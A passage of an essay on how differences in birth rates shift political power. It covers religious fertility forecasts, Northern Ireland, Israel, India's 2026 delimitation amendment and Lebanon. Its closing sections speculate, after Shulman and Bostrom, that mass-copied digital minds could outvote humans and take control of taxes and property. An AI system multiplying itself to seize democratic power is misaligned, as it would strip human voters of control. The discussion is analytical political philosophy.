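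If too few children of religious families stay religious to break even, higher fertility won't raise the religious share of the population, even in the long run. Religious families in France and elsewhere in Europe have probably been larger than secular ones since the eighteenth or nineteenth century, yet France is now among the least religious countries in the world.

The book's examples have had a mixed record since 2010. It cited the sociologist Rodney Stark's projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, which assumed a supposedly cautious growth rate of 30 percent a decade. The church reported 14.1 million members in 2010 and 16.7 million in 2020, a rise of 18 percent. The number of children it added each year fell from 121,000 in 2010 to 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. Kaufmann replied to similar doubts that births in Utah were only following the national decline, which would preserve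 the Mormons' advantage. That is a fair point about the Mormon share of the population, but it doesn't support the forecast of 63 million.

He also described Quiverfull, an American Protestant movement that rejects birth control and had tens of thousands of followers. If it had 50,000 in 2010 and doubled every eighteen years, which is very fast, it would have 1.6 million by 2100, about half a percent of today's American population. He gave Calvinist towns in the Netherlands as another example, but the party that most of their voters support still gets only about 2 percent of the national vote. A small group needs both an extraordinary birth rate and several generations to gain political influence outside its own district.

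The thesis has held up better for the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews. Both still have very large families, and most of their children stay in the community. Leaving usually means losing friends and family as well as a place of worship. Their growth fits the arithmetic of differential fertility, but few groups are like them, and in the United States neither is nearly large enough to decide a national election.

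Recent figures on religion as a whole fit Kaufmann's prediction better than those of ten years ago. Pew Research Center's large survey of 2023–24 found that 62 percent of American adults were Christian and 29 percent had no religion. The Christian share was down from 78 percent in 2007 but had hardly changed since 2019. This could be the start of the plateau he predicted, 25 years early, or just a pause. Only 46 percent of adults under 25 were Christian, compared with 80 percent of the oldest adults, so the share will fall again as older people die, unless the young become more religious as they age or immigrants make up the difference. The share has been level for too few years for birth rates to be the cause.

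### Births beside migration

Kaufmann himself gives migration a large role. In the 2000s, the number of religious people fell by more than two million in England and Wales but rose by 440,000 in London, where 1.6 million people who were not white Britons settled during the decade. Differences in family size could not have produced London's increase in ten years. Pew Research Center estimates that migration also accounted for about 60 percent of the growth in Europe's Muslim population between 2010 and 2016.

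An adult immigrant can vote as soon as she becomes a citizen, which often takes less than the eighteen years a baby needs. Migration and births are hard to separate for long, because immigrants' children count as births. But governments decide how many immigrants to admit and whom to naturalise, while they leave family size to citizens. The largest demographic changes in these electorates have come mostly through immigration, which existing voters can control.

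Population growth has had larger effects on world opinion than on opinion within any of these countries. In *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026) scored support for women's equality in work, education and politics from 0 to 100 in 78 countries. Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the average adult's rose only from 52.7 to 55.2, partly because less egalitarian countries grew faster. Had each country kept its 1995 share of the total population, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0. Differences in population growth therefore reduced the rise by about two-fifths.

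Those countries don't vote together, so the effect doesn't change any election unless people move. Within countries, the gap was much smaller. Women with less egalitarian views had 0.17 more children on average and had them about a year and a half earlier. If half the women in a population held such views, women averaged 2.2 children overall, and every child adopted their mother's view, the extra children would raise the less egalitarian share from 50% to about 52% in a generation. Earlier births would add a little more.

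Estimates suggest that differential fertility shifts the balance between the broad political camps in the United States and Europe by roughly two to four percentage points a generation, and by less where many children leave their parents' side. Shifts caused by people changing their minds have been several times larger and much faster, but they can reverse, whereas a lasting difference in family size keeps moving the balance in the same direction. For births to outpace changes of mind, a group needs families two or three times the usual size, must keep most of its children on its side, and must already be large enough for the gain to be noticeable.

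## Four countries where birth rates bear on power

In Northern Ireland and Israel, some communities have had large enough families for long enough to change the balance of power, and the law allows population growth to have this effect. India has instead fixed each state's share of parliamentary seats, and Lebanon each religious community's share, so births cannot change those shares.

### Northern Ireland

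The British Parliament created Northern Ireland in 1920 out of six of the nine counties of Ulster. Protestants outnumbered Catholics by about two to one in those six counties, whereas the split across all nine would have been closer to 56 to 44. Most Protestants were unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and most Catholics were nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. This border therefore gave unionists a secure majority for as long as the ratio lasted.

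Catholics in Northern Ireland had larger families, but their share of the population barely rose for decades because they also emigrated at a higher rate. It was 33.5 percent in the 1926 census and 34.9 percent in 1961. A member who emigrates is as much of an electoral loss to a community as one who changes sides. The Catholic share rose much faster once the difference in emigration narrowed.

Exact comparisons over the whole century are difficult because many people refused to answer the religion question in 1971 and 1981, and because the main measure since 2001 has counted people with no religion under the religion they grew up in, if any. On that measure, Catholics overtook Protestants over the last three censuses.

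| Census | Catholic | Protestant and other Christian | Other religion or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 43.8% | 53.1% | 3.1% |
| 2011 | 45.1% | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| 2021 | 45.7% | 43.5% | 10.8% |

The Catholic share rose by only 1.9 percentage points in those twenty years, while the Protestant share fell by 9.6. Protestants are older on average, so more of them die each year. Most of their lost share went to people with no religious background. Some of the Catholic gain came from Polish and Lithuanian immigrants rather than births.

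In the early 1970s, Catholic women in Northern Ireland were having at least one more child on average than Protestant women. Families have since shrunk in both communities, but more among Catholics, and the difference is now a fraction of a child. Catholics are still the younger population because of the larger families they had in the past. About half of schoolchildren are Catholic and about three in ten are Protestant.

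Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which ended most of the violence of the previous thirty years, Northern Ireland will leave the United Kingdom if a majority of those voting in a referendum choose a united Ireland and the Republic of Ireland agrees. A majority of one vote is enough. The British minister for Northern Ireland must call a referendum if a majority for unity seems likely, and at least seven years must pass between referendums. A majority that came from the large Catholic families of the 1970s would count as much as one that came from Protestants changing their minds.

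Unionists had good reason to accept this rule in 1998, since it kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom for the time being. They had also relied on majority rule since 1920, so it was awkward to abandon it as their majority shrank.

Earlier unionist politicians had been less willing to accept the effect of births on elections, and had tried to block it. An official inquiry led by Lord Cameron found that Derry, Northern Ireland's second-largest city, had 14,429 Catholic voters and 8,781 others in 1967. Unionists still held twelve of the twenty council seats, because the ward boundaries packed most of the Catholics into one ward. Property rules for local elections also excluded more Catholics than Protestants. Anger at these arrangements helped start the civil rights movement, and the government abandoned them within a few years.

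### The voters on neither side

Growth in the Catholic population has not produced matching growth in the nationalist vote. Nationalist parties won about 40 percent of first-preference votes in the first election to the new Northern Ireland Assembly, in 1998, and about 40 percent again in 2022. Over the same period, the unionist vote fell from about 50 percent to about 42 percent. The Alliance Party, which takes no position on Irish unity, benefited most, rising from 6 of the Assembly's 108 seats to 17 of 90.

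In the Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey, an annual academic study, a third of people in 1998 said they thought of themselves as neither unionist nor nationalist. The share reached half in 2018 and has since been nearer two in five. National identity has also become less clearly divided between British and Irish. In the 2021 census, 31.9 percent called themselves British only, 29.1 percent Irish only and 19.8 percent Northern Irish only.

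A poll for the Irish Times and the research project ARINS in late 2022 found that about 55 percent of Catholics would vote for unity and about a fifth against. About 4 percent of Protestants would vote for it. If a third of everyone else would too, multiplying each group's 2021 share by its support gives about 30 percent for unity. At recent rates, it would take generations for the electorate to become 60 percent Catholic, 25 percent Protestant and 15 percent neither. Even then, if support within each group stayed the same, only 39 percent would vote for unity. Some of the undecided would presumably come down in favour, but a majority would need a good deal of persuasion as well as births.

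Births have already affected who holds office. Sinn Féin, the larger nationalist party, won the most Assembly seats in 2022, helped by a divided unionist vote, and its leader there, Michelle O'Neill, became first minister in 2024. But the first minister has the same powers as the deputy first minister, who must come from the other side, and important votes in the Assembly need support from both unionists and nationalists. This limits what a community can gain from growing, although a simple majority can still decide which country Northern Ireland belongs to. The voting rule also disadvantages Alliance members, who count as neither unionist nor nationalist, so their votes don't count towards the support needed from each side.

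### Israel

Israel elects all 120 members of its parliament, the Knesset, from a single national constituency by proportional representation. Births therefore affect its elections only once the children are old enough to vote.

Ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are about 14 percent of Israel's population. Haredi women average about 6.4 children, and most of their children stay in the community. The average was above seven in the early 2000s and fell after the government cut child allowances. Arabs are about 21 percent of the population. Muslim women in Israel averaged more than nine children in the 1960s but now average fewer than three, slightly below the Jewish average of about three. Fears in the last century that Arab births would end the Jewish majority within Israel were based on a fertility gap that has since disappeared.

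Haredim are only about a tenth of Israeli adults because more than half of Haredim are children or teenagers. If Haredi women are also a tenth of women of childbearing age, other women average 2.5 children, and no one leaves the community, the share formula gives Haredim 22 percent of the next generation. That would double their share of adults in about thirty years. The Central Bureau of Statistics projected in 2017 that Haredim would be 32 percent of Israelis by 2065.

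Haredi parties have not grown nearly as steadily. Shas appeals mainly to Jews whose families came from the Middle East and North Africa, including many who are not Haredi. The other Haredi parties, which have usually run together as United Torah Judaism since 1992, rely more on Haredi voters.

| Election | Shas | Other Haredi parties | Total, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | – | 4 | 4 |
| 1988 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
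| 1999 | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| 2009 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| 2015 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022 | 11 | 7 | 18 |

The jump from 4 seats to 22 in eighteen years was much too fast for births to explain. Shas, founded in the early 1980s, grew by winning over existing voters, and later lost some of them. United Torah Judaism is a better guide to the effect of births. It gained only two seats between 1999 and 2022, although the Haredi population grew by about 4 percent a year. The parties' influence depends as much on how much other parties need their support to govern as on how many seats they hold, because no party has ever won a majority in the Knesset and several governments could not have survived without Haredi support.

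Arab parties show that a large population can bring little power without that kind of bargaining position. They won ten seats in 2022, about 8 percent of the Knesset. That was less than the Arab share of the population, partly because many Arabs are too young to vote, turnout was low, and most Palestinians in East Jerusalem are counted in the population but are not citizens and cannot vote in Knesset elections. A third Arab party also fell just short of the 3.25 percent of votes it needed to win any seats. In 2021 one Arab party, Ra'am, joined a governing coalition for the first time, but it lasted only a year.

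### Military service

Most Jewish Israelis have to serve in the army. In 1948, the first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, let 400 Haredi religious students postpone their service. Later governments raised the number, and in 1977 Menachem Begin's government removed the limit. By 2024 more than 60,000 men had deferments. In June of that year, with the army short of soldiers for the war in Gaza, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had no legal basis for leaving them out of the draft. The two Haredi parties demanded a new law to exempt the students, and left Benjamin Netanyahu's cabinet in July 2025 when they did not get one.

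Differential fertility contributed to both sides of this dispute. An exemption for 400 students took very few recruits from the army, but one for a seventh of the population takes a large share of its potential recruits. The exempted group's growth also gives it more votes to defend the exemption.

Israel has responded mainly by trying to draft Haredim and by cutting subsidies to men who avoid the draft. Avigdor Liberman, who leads a secular party, has gone further and called for people who refuse to serve to lose the vote. That penalty would be severe, but it would depend on what a person does as an adult. A Haredi man who served would keep his vote however many siblings he had.

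Israel manages its demographic balance through immigration law. The Law of Return gives Jews and many of their relatives a right to immigrate, while a law first passed in 2003 bars most Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza from gaining residence by marrying an Israeli. When that law came up for renewal in 2021, Yair Lapid, then foreign minister, said openly that one of its purposes was to protect the Jewish majority. As in the American citizenship case, Israeli law treats adults who arrive very differently from children of existing citizens.

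### India's frozen seats

India's constitution requires seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, to be divided among the states in proportion to population. Officials adjusted the shares after the censuses of 1951, 1961 and 1971. In 1976, Indira Gandhi's government was ruling under a state of emergency and pressing people to have fewer children, in many cases by coerced sterilisation. That year, parliament froze each state's share at its 1971 level until after the 2001 census. Patel (2026) explains in *What the delimitation fight means and why this time is different* that the aim was to keep states that promoted family planning from losing seats to states that did not. The next government repealed much of the constitutional amendment that contained the freeze, but kept the freeze.

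In 2001 India's Parliament extended the freeze on each state's number of seats until the first census after 2026. The official reason was to motivate state governments to stabilise their populations, according to *Issues for Consideration* (Surya and Sriram, 2026), a briefing from the Indian research organisation PRS. Officials could still redraw constituencies inside each state, and finished doing so in 2008. A fast-growing city could therefore gain seats from the countryside around it, but a fast-growing state such as Rajasthan could not gain any from a slower-growing one such as Kerala.

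The population of northern India has grown much faster than that of the south since 1971. By the 2011 census, Kerala had about 1.67 million people for each of its 20 seats, and Rajasthan had 2.74 million for each of its 25. If the two states had similar proportions of voters, a vote in Kerala carried about 1.6 times as much weight as one in Rajasthan. The maximum deviation, the measure used in *Evenwel*, is 48 percent between the average seats in these two states alone, while the usual American limit is 10 percent. That limit applies within states, however, and the gap is far wider in the US Senate, where Wyoming and California have two members each.

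### The April bill and the December amendment

In April 2026, Narendra Modi's government proposed to end the freeze. Its bill would have divided seats by population again, using the 2011 census, and raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 members to 850. It would also have brought forward a plan to reserve a third of seats for women. Parliament had approved that plan in 2023 but tied it to a census that would probably come too late for the 2029 election.

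A larger house meant no state needed to lose seats. Surya and Sriram calculated that if the total rose by half, Kerala would go from 20 seats to 22 and Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, from 80 to 133. But Kerala's share of the house would fall from 3.7 percent to 2.7. If the Lok Sabha had stayed at about its present size, Kerala would have lost five seats and Tamil Nadu seven. The bill also let Parliament decide by a simple majority when to redivide the seats and which census to use, so a government with a majority in the Lok Sabha would have had a great deal of control over the timing.

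On April 17, the bill won 298 votes to 230, but it needed 352, two-thirds of those voting.

The government came back in late November with the 132nd Amendment. It keeps the larger house and the seats for women, but gives every state 50 percent more seats and freezes the states' shares at their 1971 level until 2051. Boundaries within the states will follow the latest published census. Home Minister Amit Shah told the upper house that the 1971 basis would fully protect the smaller and southern states, according to IANS's *No reduction in southern states' LS seats after delimitation* (2026). In India, delimitation means redrawing constituencies and redividing seats.

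This concession changed the result. The DMK, a Tamil Nadu party that had opposed the April bill, voted in favour, as did one faction of the Nationalist Congress Party. The amendment passed the Lok Sabha on December 1 by 363 votes to 166, ten more than it needed (Stephen, *India's Lok Sabha passes Delimitation Bill*). Two days later it passed the upper house by 177 to 65 (Bakshi, 2026, *Constitution 132nd Amendment Bill On Delimitation Crosses Rajya Sabha By 177-65*).

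The 132nd Amendment Bill is not yet law. IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) explains that at least half of the 28 state legislatures must ratify an amendment affecting the states' representation in Parliament before the President can sign it. Bihar, Andhra Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Manipur and Assam ratified it on December 7, according to The Hitavada's *5 States ratify 132nd Constitutional Amendment* (2026). At least eight more states planned to take it up by December 11. On December 9, IANS's *Chhattisgarh, Rajasthan Assemblies to take up ratification of Constitution amendment bill* (2026) reported that ratification was still under way. The ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and its allies govern 20 states, so they should have little trouble reaching the required 14.

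The table compares the two plans. The April figures are projections by Surya and Sriram, and the December figures come from Tiwari's *Hindi Belt Loses Out as Delimitation Bill Sidesteps "One Person, One Vote"*. The last column shows each state's 2011 population per seat under the amendment.

| State | People in 2011 (millions) | Seats now | April bill | 132nd Amendment | People per seat (millions) |
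|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33.4 | 20 | 22 | 30 | 1.11 |
| Tamil Nadu | 72.1 | 39 | 48 | 59 | 1.22 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 199.8 | 80 | 133 | 120 | 1.67 |
| Bihar | 104.1 | 40 | 69 | 60 | 1.73 |
| Rajasthan | 68.5 | 25 | 46 | 38 | 1.80 |

Every member will represent fewer people, but the gap between the states will hardly change. Rajasthan will have 62 percent more people per seat than Kerala, compared with 64 percent now, and that difference comes only from rounding Rajasthan's 37.5 seats up to 38. These figures use 2011 populations, so the real gap is probably wider, and it will keep widening if the north continues to grow faster.

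Rounding matters more in the smallest places. Tiwari's total is 824 seats because he rounds one and a half seats up to two. This would give two members to Lakshadweep, a group of islands with 64,473 people in 2011. Hindustan Times' *543 to 816* (2026) gets 816 by applying the increase only to states and territories that already have more than one seat.

PRS estimates that Uttar Pradesh will have 17 fewer seats than its population would justify, Bihar 15 fewer and Rajasthan 10 fewer, according to a report in the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026). Bihar's legislature was nevertheless among the first to ratify the amendment. Its governing parties belong to Modi's alliance and evidently put loyalty to it above the 15 seats.

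### Equal votes and a promise to the south

Critics of the freeze appeal to B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution and summed up its political principle as "one man, one vote and one vote, one value" (quoted by Tiwari from PRS). Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) argues that India has drifted further from this ideal. Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026) adds that the north needs more seats because its electorate has grown steadily, especially since 2004. This complaint is stronger than one about population alone, because the children whom the freeze originally left out of the count have grown up and their own votes now carry less weight.

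Southern politicians reply that their states followed national policy and should not lose power for it. Patel notes that they also say their states contribute a larger share of national revenue. The revenue argument has little to do with births, and few people would accept it if it were applied to individuals, since it would give a rich man more votes than a poor one.

The argument from national policy is stronger. The central government asked the states to slow their growth, and in effect promised that they would not lose seats by doing so. A state government that spent money and political goodwill on family planning could fairly object if the promise lapsed just when it became valuable. Yet the promise was originally to last until 2001, and by 2051 it will have lasted seventy-five years. The freeze also seems to explain little of the fall in births. Families in Kerala were getting smaller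 before 1976, as girls stayed in school longer and fewer children died.

The freeze no longer makes much sense as an incentive. In India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, Rajasthan's fertility rate was 2.0 children per woman, close to the 1.8 in Kerala and Tamil Nadu, while Bihar's was still 3.0. Rajasthan has therefore done most of what the policy was meant to encourage, but a longer freeze will still hold its share of seats at its 1971 level. Votes there carry less weight whatever the size of the voter's own family, and the people affected chose neither the policy nor how many children their parents had.

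The freeze can also protect groups for reasons unrelated to family planning, but it offers Assam's indigenous groups little protection from the growth of other groups in the state, because it fixes shares between states and lets population shape constituencies within them. The Sentinel's *Assam Assembly Ratifies 132nd Constitutional Amendment Bill* quotes a warning from the debate in Assam that delimitation by population alone would threaten indigenous people. In that state's politics, such warnings usually refer to the growth of the Muslim population of Bengali origin.

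The freeze has drawbacks, but it disenfranchises nobody. Every adult citizen in Rajasthan can vote, in a constituency that elects a member on the same terms as any other. Votes there carry less weight because of the state in which they are cast, regardless of who the voters' parents are. If a construction worker from a family of eight moves from Bihar to Kerala and registers there, his vote will carry as much weight as that of anyone born in Kerala. The freeze stops seats from moving between states as their populations change, whether through births, deaths or migration.

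### Lebanon without a census

Lebanon's last official census, taken under French rule in 1932, found that Christians were just over half of the resident population. When Lebanon became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed to share power among the religious communities. The president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and, by custom, the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Christians would have six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims, with the Druze counted among the Muslims.

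Over the following decades, Muslims, especially Shia, had more children on average than Christians, and many Christians emigrated. By the 1970s, most observers thought that Muslims were the majority. Muslim politicians asked for a larger share of power, and Christian politicians resisted a new census, which would have strengthened the Muslims' case. This dispute helped cause the civil war that began in 1975 and killed around 150,000 people, as did Palestinian militias, foreign intervention and disagreement over Lebanon's place in the Arab world. The refusal to hold a census left no peaceful procedure for adjusting each group's share of power as the population changed.

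The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end the war, changed the ratio to one to one. Today Christians have 64 of the 128 seats, Sunnis and Shia 27 each, the Druze eight and the Alawites two. Estimates based on voter rolls suggest that Christians are a little over a third of registered voters. If they are 35 percent, there are slightly more than half as many Christian voters per Christian seat as Muslim voters per Muslim seat. This gap is wider than the one between Rajasthan and Kerala, and it depends on religious community, which officials record from birth, usually following the father's.

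Births still have some effect on elections in Lebanon, because all the voters in a district can vote for any of its seats, whatever their own religion. Where Shia and Maronites share a district, Shia voters can help choose a Maronite member. Christian politicians have complained since the civil war that Muslim majorities elect many of the Christian members. In 2013 several Christian parties backed a proposal under which voters could choose only candidates from their own community. It failed, but a 2017 electoral law introduced proportional representation and gave each voter a preferential vote for one candidate, partly to give Christians more influence over Christian seats.

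Naturalisation also threatens a system that depends on religious balance. Lebanese women generally cannot pass citizenship to their children, and Lebanon has refused citizenship to most Palestinian refugees, who are largely Sunni. Politicians defend both policies partly on the grounds that they preserve the balance. As a result, many people born in Lebanon cannot vote as adults, which is a far more serious exclusion than anything in India's freeze.

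Under the Taif Agreement, the fixed shares were meant to be temporary and steps were to be taken toward ending them, but they are still in place more than thirty-five years later. Defenders of the system argue that a small country with eighteen recognised communities, several of which have had their own militias, can't risk letting one of them win outright. That is a reason to prevent any group from governing alone, but not a reason to make the shares equal or for Lebanon to avoid counting each group's members.

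### What separates the pairs

Speed does not explain why India and Lebanon stopped births from shifting power while Northern Ireland and Israel let them. The north of India gained on the south over half a century, and the Muslim share of Lebanon's population rose over decades. Catholics in Northern Ireland grew at a similar pace, and Haredim in Israel have grown faster than any of these groups. If slowness were enough to make a shift acceptable, India would have had little reason to freeze its allocation of seats.

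It also doesn't seem to matter much whether people can predict how the children will vote. In 1998, a Catholic upbringing was a good guide to a person's view on Irish unity, but the agreement still let a simple majority decide. India's freeze isn't based on any assumption about people's opinions. Southern politicians would object to losing seats to Uttar Pradesh even if its voters were evenly divided between the parties, because the state's members would still have reason to favour it when Parliament shared out money.

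A clearer difference is how far each country treats political power as shared among groups. India is a union of states and Lebanon a settlement between religious communities, and people in both see parliamentary seats as partly belonging to those groups. When one group grows, it therefore looks to the others like a breach of the agreement. Israel counts votes nationally, and no agreement ever gave Haredim or Arabs a fixed number of seats. Northern Ireland combines the two approaches, because its two sides agreed on fixed protections in everyday government but left sovereignty to a majority of individual voters.

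Bargaining power also matters. Modi's government lost in April when it ignored the southern parties' fears, and won in December with ten votes to spare after it gave way. Christian leaders in Lebanon could refuse a census because the state could not function without them. Unionists had no comparable veto over a referendum once they signed the 1998 agreement, and Israeli parties that might want to limit Haredi influence have often needed Haredi votes to govern. Four countries are too few to separate principle from bargaining power with much confidence, and those that accepted the effects of births may have done so only because the losers could not prevent them.

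None of the four countries limits how many children citizens may have, or makes an adult citizen's vote count for less because she comes from a large family. India and Lebanon intervened at a later stage, when they allocated seats. India's method harms individuals much less than Lebanon's, because people can escape its effects by moving to another state and officials don't have to classify them by religion. It shows that a democracy can stop a growing population from gaining seats without taking away anyone's vote. However, the people whose votes count for less are often not the ones whose choices caused the growth.

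## The slowness of births and the speed of copying

A child born in the United States in December 2026 will turn eighteen a month after the 2044 presidential election, so she will first be able to vote for president in 2048. In the meantime, other people can do much to offset any advantage her birth might give her parents' party. This delay may help to explain why most democracies do nothing to counter the electoral effects of births, although it did not stop India from freezing the number of seats held by its growing states.

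### What eighteen years allows

Rivals can use the time to win the children over. Tufts Now's *Young Voters Shifted Toward Trump but Still Favored Harris Overall* (2024) reported that support for Donald Trump among young voters rose from 36 percent in 2020 to 46 percent in 2024. Nearly half of the almost 50 million people in this age group voted, so ten points came to more than two million votes. The change took only four years, though some of it came from new voters replacing those who had aged out of the group, and some may have come from differences in who turned out.

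Rivals can also recruit adults or have more children themselves, though those children will also take eighteen years to reach voting age. Sometimes the fertility gap closes without any effort by rivals, as it did between Muslim and Jewish women in Israel.

A group that expects to be outnumbered has time to negotiate over what a majority may decide. Unionists in Northern Ireland secured a share in government while they still had more votes than nationalists. But the time also allows worse responses, such as gerrymandering the ward boundaries in Derry.

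The delay makes births nearly useless to politicians as a source of votes. An American president can serve two terms, so a child conceived because of a policy announced on the first day will reach voting age more than ten years after the president leaves office. Romania's dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu banned most abortions in 1966, and births nearly doubled the next year. He wanted workers rather than voters, but many of the people in the crowds that overthrew him in 1989 were in their early twenties and had been born because of the ban.

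Churches and national movements outlast politicians and can afford to wait. The delay also does nothing about apportionment, which counts babies.

### The price of a million votes

Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory (2026), in *Births*, counted 3,606,400 babies born in the United States in 2025. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025), 154 million people voted in 2024, or 65.3 percent of citizens of voting age. That implies there were about 236 million citizens of voting age, or about 65 for every baby born in 2025.

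Stetkiewicz and Searles estimated in *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote* that close to 8.5 million people would join the electorate as they reached voting age between the 2024 and 2026 elections, or more than four million a year. Fewer will join in the 2040s unless immigration makes up the difference, because births per thousand women of childbearing age have fallen 23 percent since 2007.

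Many of the newcomers won't vote. Stetkiewicz and Searles put turnout among 18- and 19-year-olds at 18 percent in the 2022 midterms. For the 2024 presidential election, Medina and Hilton, in *New Data*, put it at 41 percent for that age group and 47 percent for everyone aged 18 to 29. The table uses these rates to show how many extra births would give a party a net gain of one million votes. The calculation ignores early deaths and emigration.

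| Election and age of the new voters | Turnout | Extra births if all support the party | Extra births if 80% do and 20% support its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm, 18–19 | 18% | 5.6 million | 9.3 million |
| Presidential, 18–19 | 41% | 2.4 million | 4.1 million |
| Presidential, 18–29 | 47% | 2.1 million | 3.5 million |

Suppose a group accounts for a fifth of American births, about 720,000 a year, and all its children will support its party. To get the 2.1 million extra births in the last row, its families would need to have about a quarter more children, say 2.5 instead of 2, for twelve years. The party would have its million votes about thirty years after the first of those births. If a fifth of the children voted for the other side, its net gain would be only 600,000.

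Other methods are far quicker. Persuading half a million people to switch sides, about one in 300 of those who voted in 2024, changes the margin by a million votes. A party could also gain a million votes by winning over about one in 82 of the 82 million voting-age citizens who did not vote that year.

The 2026 midterms show how much turnout can change in four years. The League of Women Voters (2026) cites a preliminary estimate that 124.3 million people voted, up from about 112 million in 2022. The increase was more than three times the number of babies born in 2025. Even so, only 49 percent of eligible Americans voted, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Historic Voter Turnout Powered Democrats’ Blue Wave* (2026). With so many eligible people not voting, anyone who wants to win an American election has little reason to start by trying to raise birth rates.

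### Voters who arrived all at once

Several democracies have enlarged their electorates quickly, which suggests that slowness is not what makes new voters acceptable. The Nineteenth Amendment, which bars American states from denying anyone the vote because of sex, took effect in August 1920, and women voted in nearly every state that November. The number of votes cast for president rose from about 18.5 million in 1916 to 26.8 million in 1920, although women in some states could already vote before the amendment.

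One opponent of the Nineteenth Amendment went to court over the number of voters it added. Time recounts that after two women registered to vote in Maryland, whose legislature had not ratified the amendment, a judge, Oscar Leser, sued to have their names removed. He and his fellow plaintiffs argued that "so great an addition to the electorate", made without the state's consent, destroyed its autonomy as a political body. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), the U.S. Supreme Court answered that the same objection would apply equally to the Fifteenth Amendment, which had protected black men's right to vote since 1870 and was certainly valid.

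The Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971. The states ratified it about a hundred days after Congress proposed it, and about 11 million people aged 18 to 20 could vote in the next presidential election.

German reunification was faster still, given how little warning there was. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and thirteen months later East and West Germans elected a parliament together. The east added about 12 million voters to some 48 million in the west. In 2002, Gerhard Schröder's governing parties won slightly fewer votes in the west than their main rivals did, but eastern votes, which still counted in full, kept them in power.

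Defenders of slowness can point out that opponents of the American changes had decades to respond, even though the votes arrived all at once. Women had campaigned for the vote since the 1840s, and Georgia had lowered its voting age to 18 in 1943. This is a reasonable answer for those two cases but not for Germany, where hardly anyone in early 1989 expected reunification within two years.

A long delay does not excuse every way of creating voters. If the Bloomingburg developers had paid a hundred couples to have one more child each, on the understanding that they would raise it to support the developers' candidates, many people would call the scheme corrupt even though the village would have had eighteen years to respond.

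Sudden additions have also met with fierce resistance. Southern states used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most black men from voting for decades after the Fifteenth Amendment. A gradual change would hardly have reduced the opposition from people who did not want black men to vote at all.

### Who approved the new voters, and who already existed

Another reply is that existing voters, or their representatives, chose to let these people in. West Germany's parliament approved the reunification treaty by 442 votes to 47. The treaty also protected the west by giving each of the largest states an extra vote in the upper house, so that the four biggest, all western, could still block constitutional amendments together. A developer who fills empty apartments with voters gives nobody a similar chance to bargain.

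But the approval was often indirect. West Germans never held a referendum on reunification, and Maryland got its women voters because other states had ratified the Nineteenth Amendment. Women's claim to the vote also didn't depend on men agreeing to it, so women would still have been wronged if enough legislatures had refused in 1920.

Majority approval can even make an abuse easier. In 1889 Republicans in Congress pushed to admit the Dakota Territory as two states rather than one, which gave the party four senators instead of two. A governing party could likewise authorise the creation of a million digital minds whose votes would keep it in power.

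Births fail the approval test because no one's representatives approve a couple's sixth child. If approval is what makes a sudden enlargement of the electorate acceptable, slowness might partly substitute for it. The neighbours have no say in whether the child is born, but they have eighteen years to adapt before she can vote, and her vote will be one among a great many. This seems to me to overstate what neighbours are owed only if it assumes that election results should stay as they are, so I take slowness to offer them fair warning rather than a right to keep winning.

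It matters more that the new voters already existed. American women and 18-year-olds lived under laws they had no part in making, and the government could draft 18-year-old men to fight in Vietnam. East Germans were about to come under West German law. Giving them all the vote brought the electorate closer to the population it governed, and nobody had created them to win an election. A person who creates voters adds to both the electorate and the population, and chooses by how much.

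However, this difference matters only until the new minds exist. Once a company has created a million digital minds with a claim to vote, they too live under laws they had no part in making, and excluding them looks much like excluding women in 1919. Objections to how they were created are therefore better directed at the company, preferably before it creates them.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might also limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. This could deter a designer who only wants votes. But it would penalise the copies for someone else's offence, whereas a fine or a prison sentence would penalise the offender.

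### Centuries of growth in a few years

The responses that work against differential fertility need time. The Haredi population in Israel has been growing by about 4 percent a year, a rate that doubles a population roughly every eighteen years. At that rate, one person's descendants would need 28 doublings, or about five centuries, to outnumber today's American electorate. If the number of copies of a digital mind doubled every month, they would outnumber that electorate in 28 months.

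Monthly doubling is only an illustration, but it shows how centuries of growth could fit into a fraction of a lifetime, as Shulman and Bostrom expect. They think growth could be exponential or faster until something else limits it. If digital minds became a huge majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over taxes, welfare payments and property.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the original paper conflates two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. Each might benefit more from resources than any human does, or there might be more of them. The distinction matters for dividing resources, but digital minds could outvote humans through numbers alone.

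The time it takes to build chips and power stations would slow copying somewhat, but an owner could switch existing computers from other work to running voters. The electorate could also change without growing. Shulman and Bostrom note that an owner could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition. Replacing a whole human electorate takes about sixty years.

Rivals could copy just as quickly, so speed alone would not guarantee anyone a lasting lead. If both sides had similar budgets, their copies might cancel out. But the result would depend on who could pay for the most hardware and who made the last batch of copies before registration closed. Human voters who did not join in would have a shrinking share of the vote, whichever side won.

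### The baby reactor

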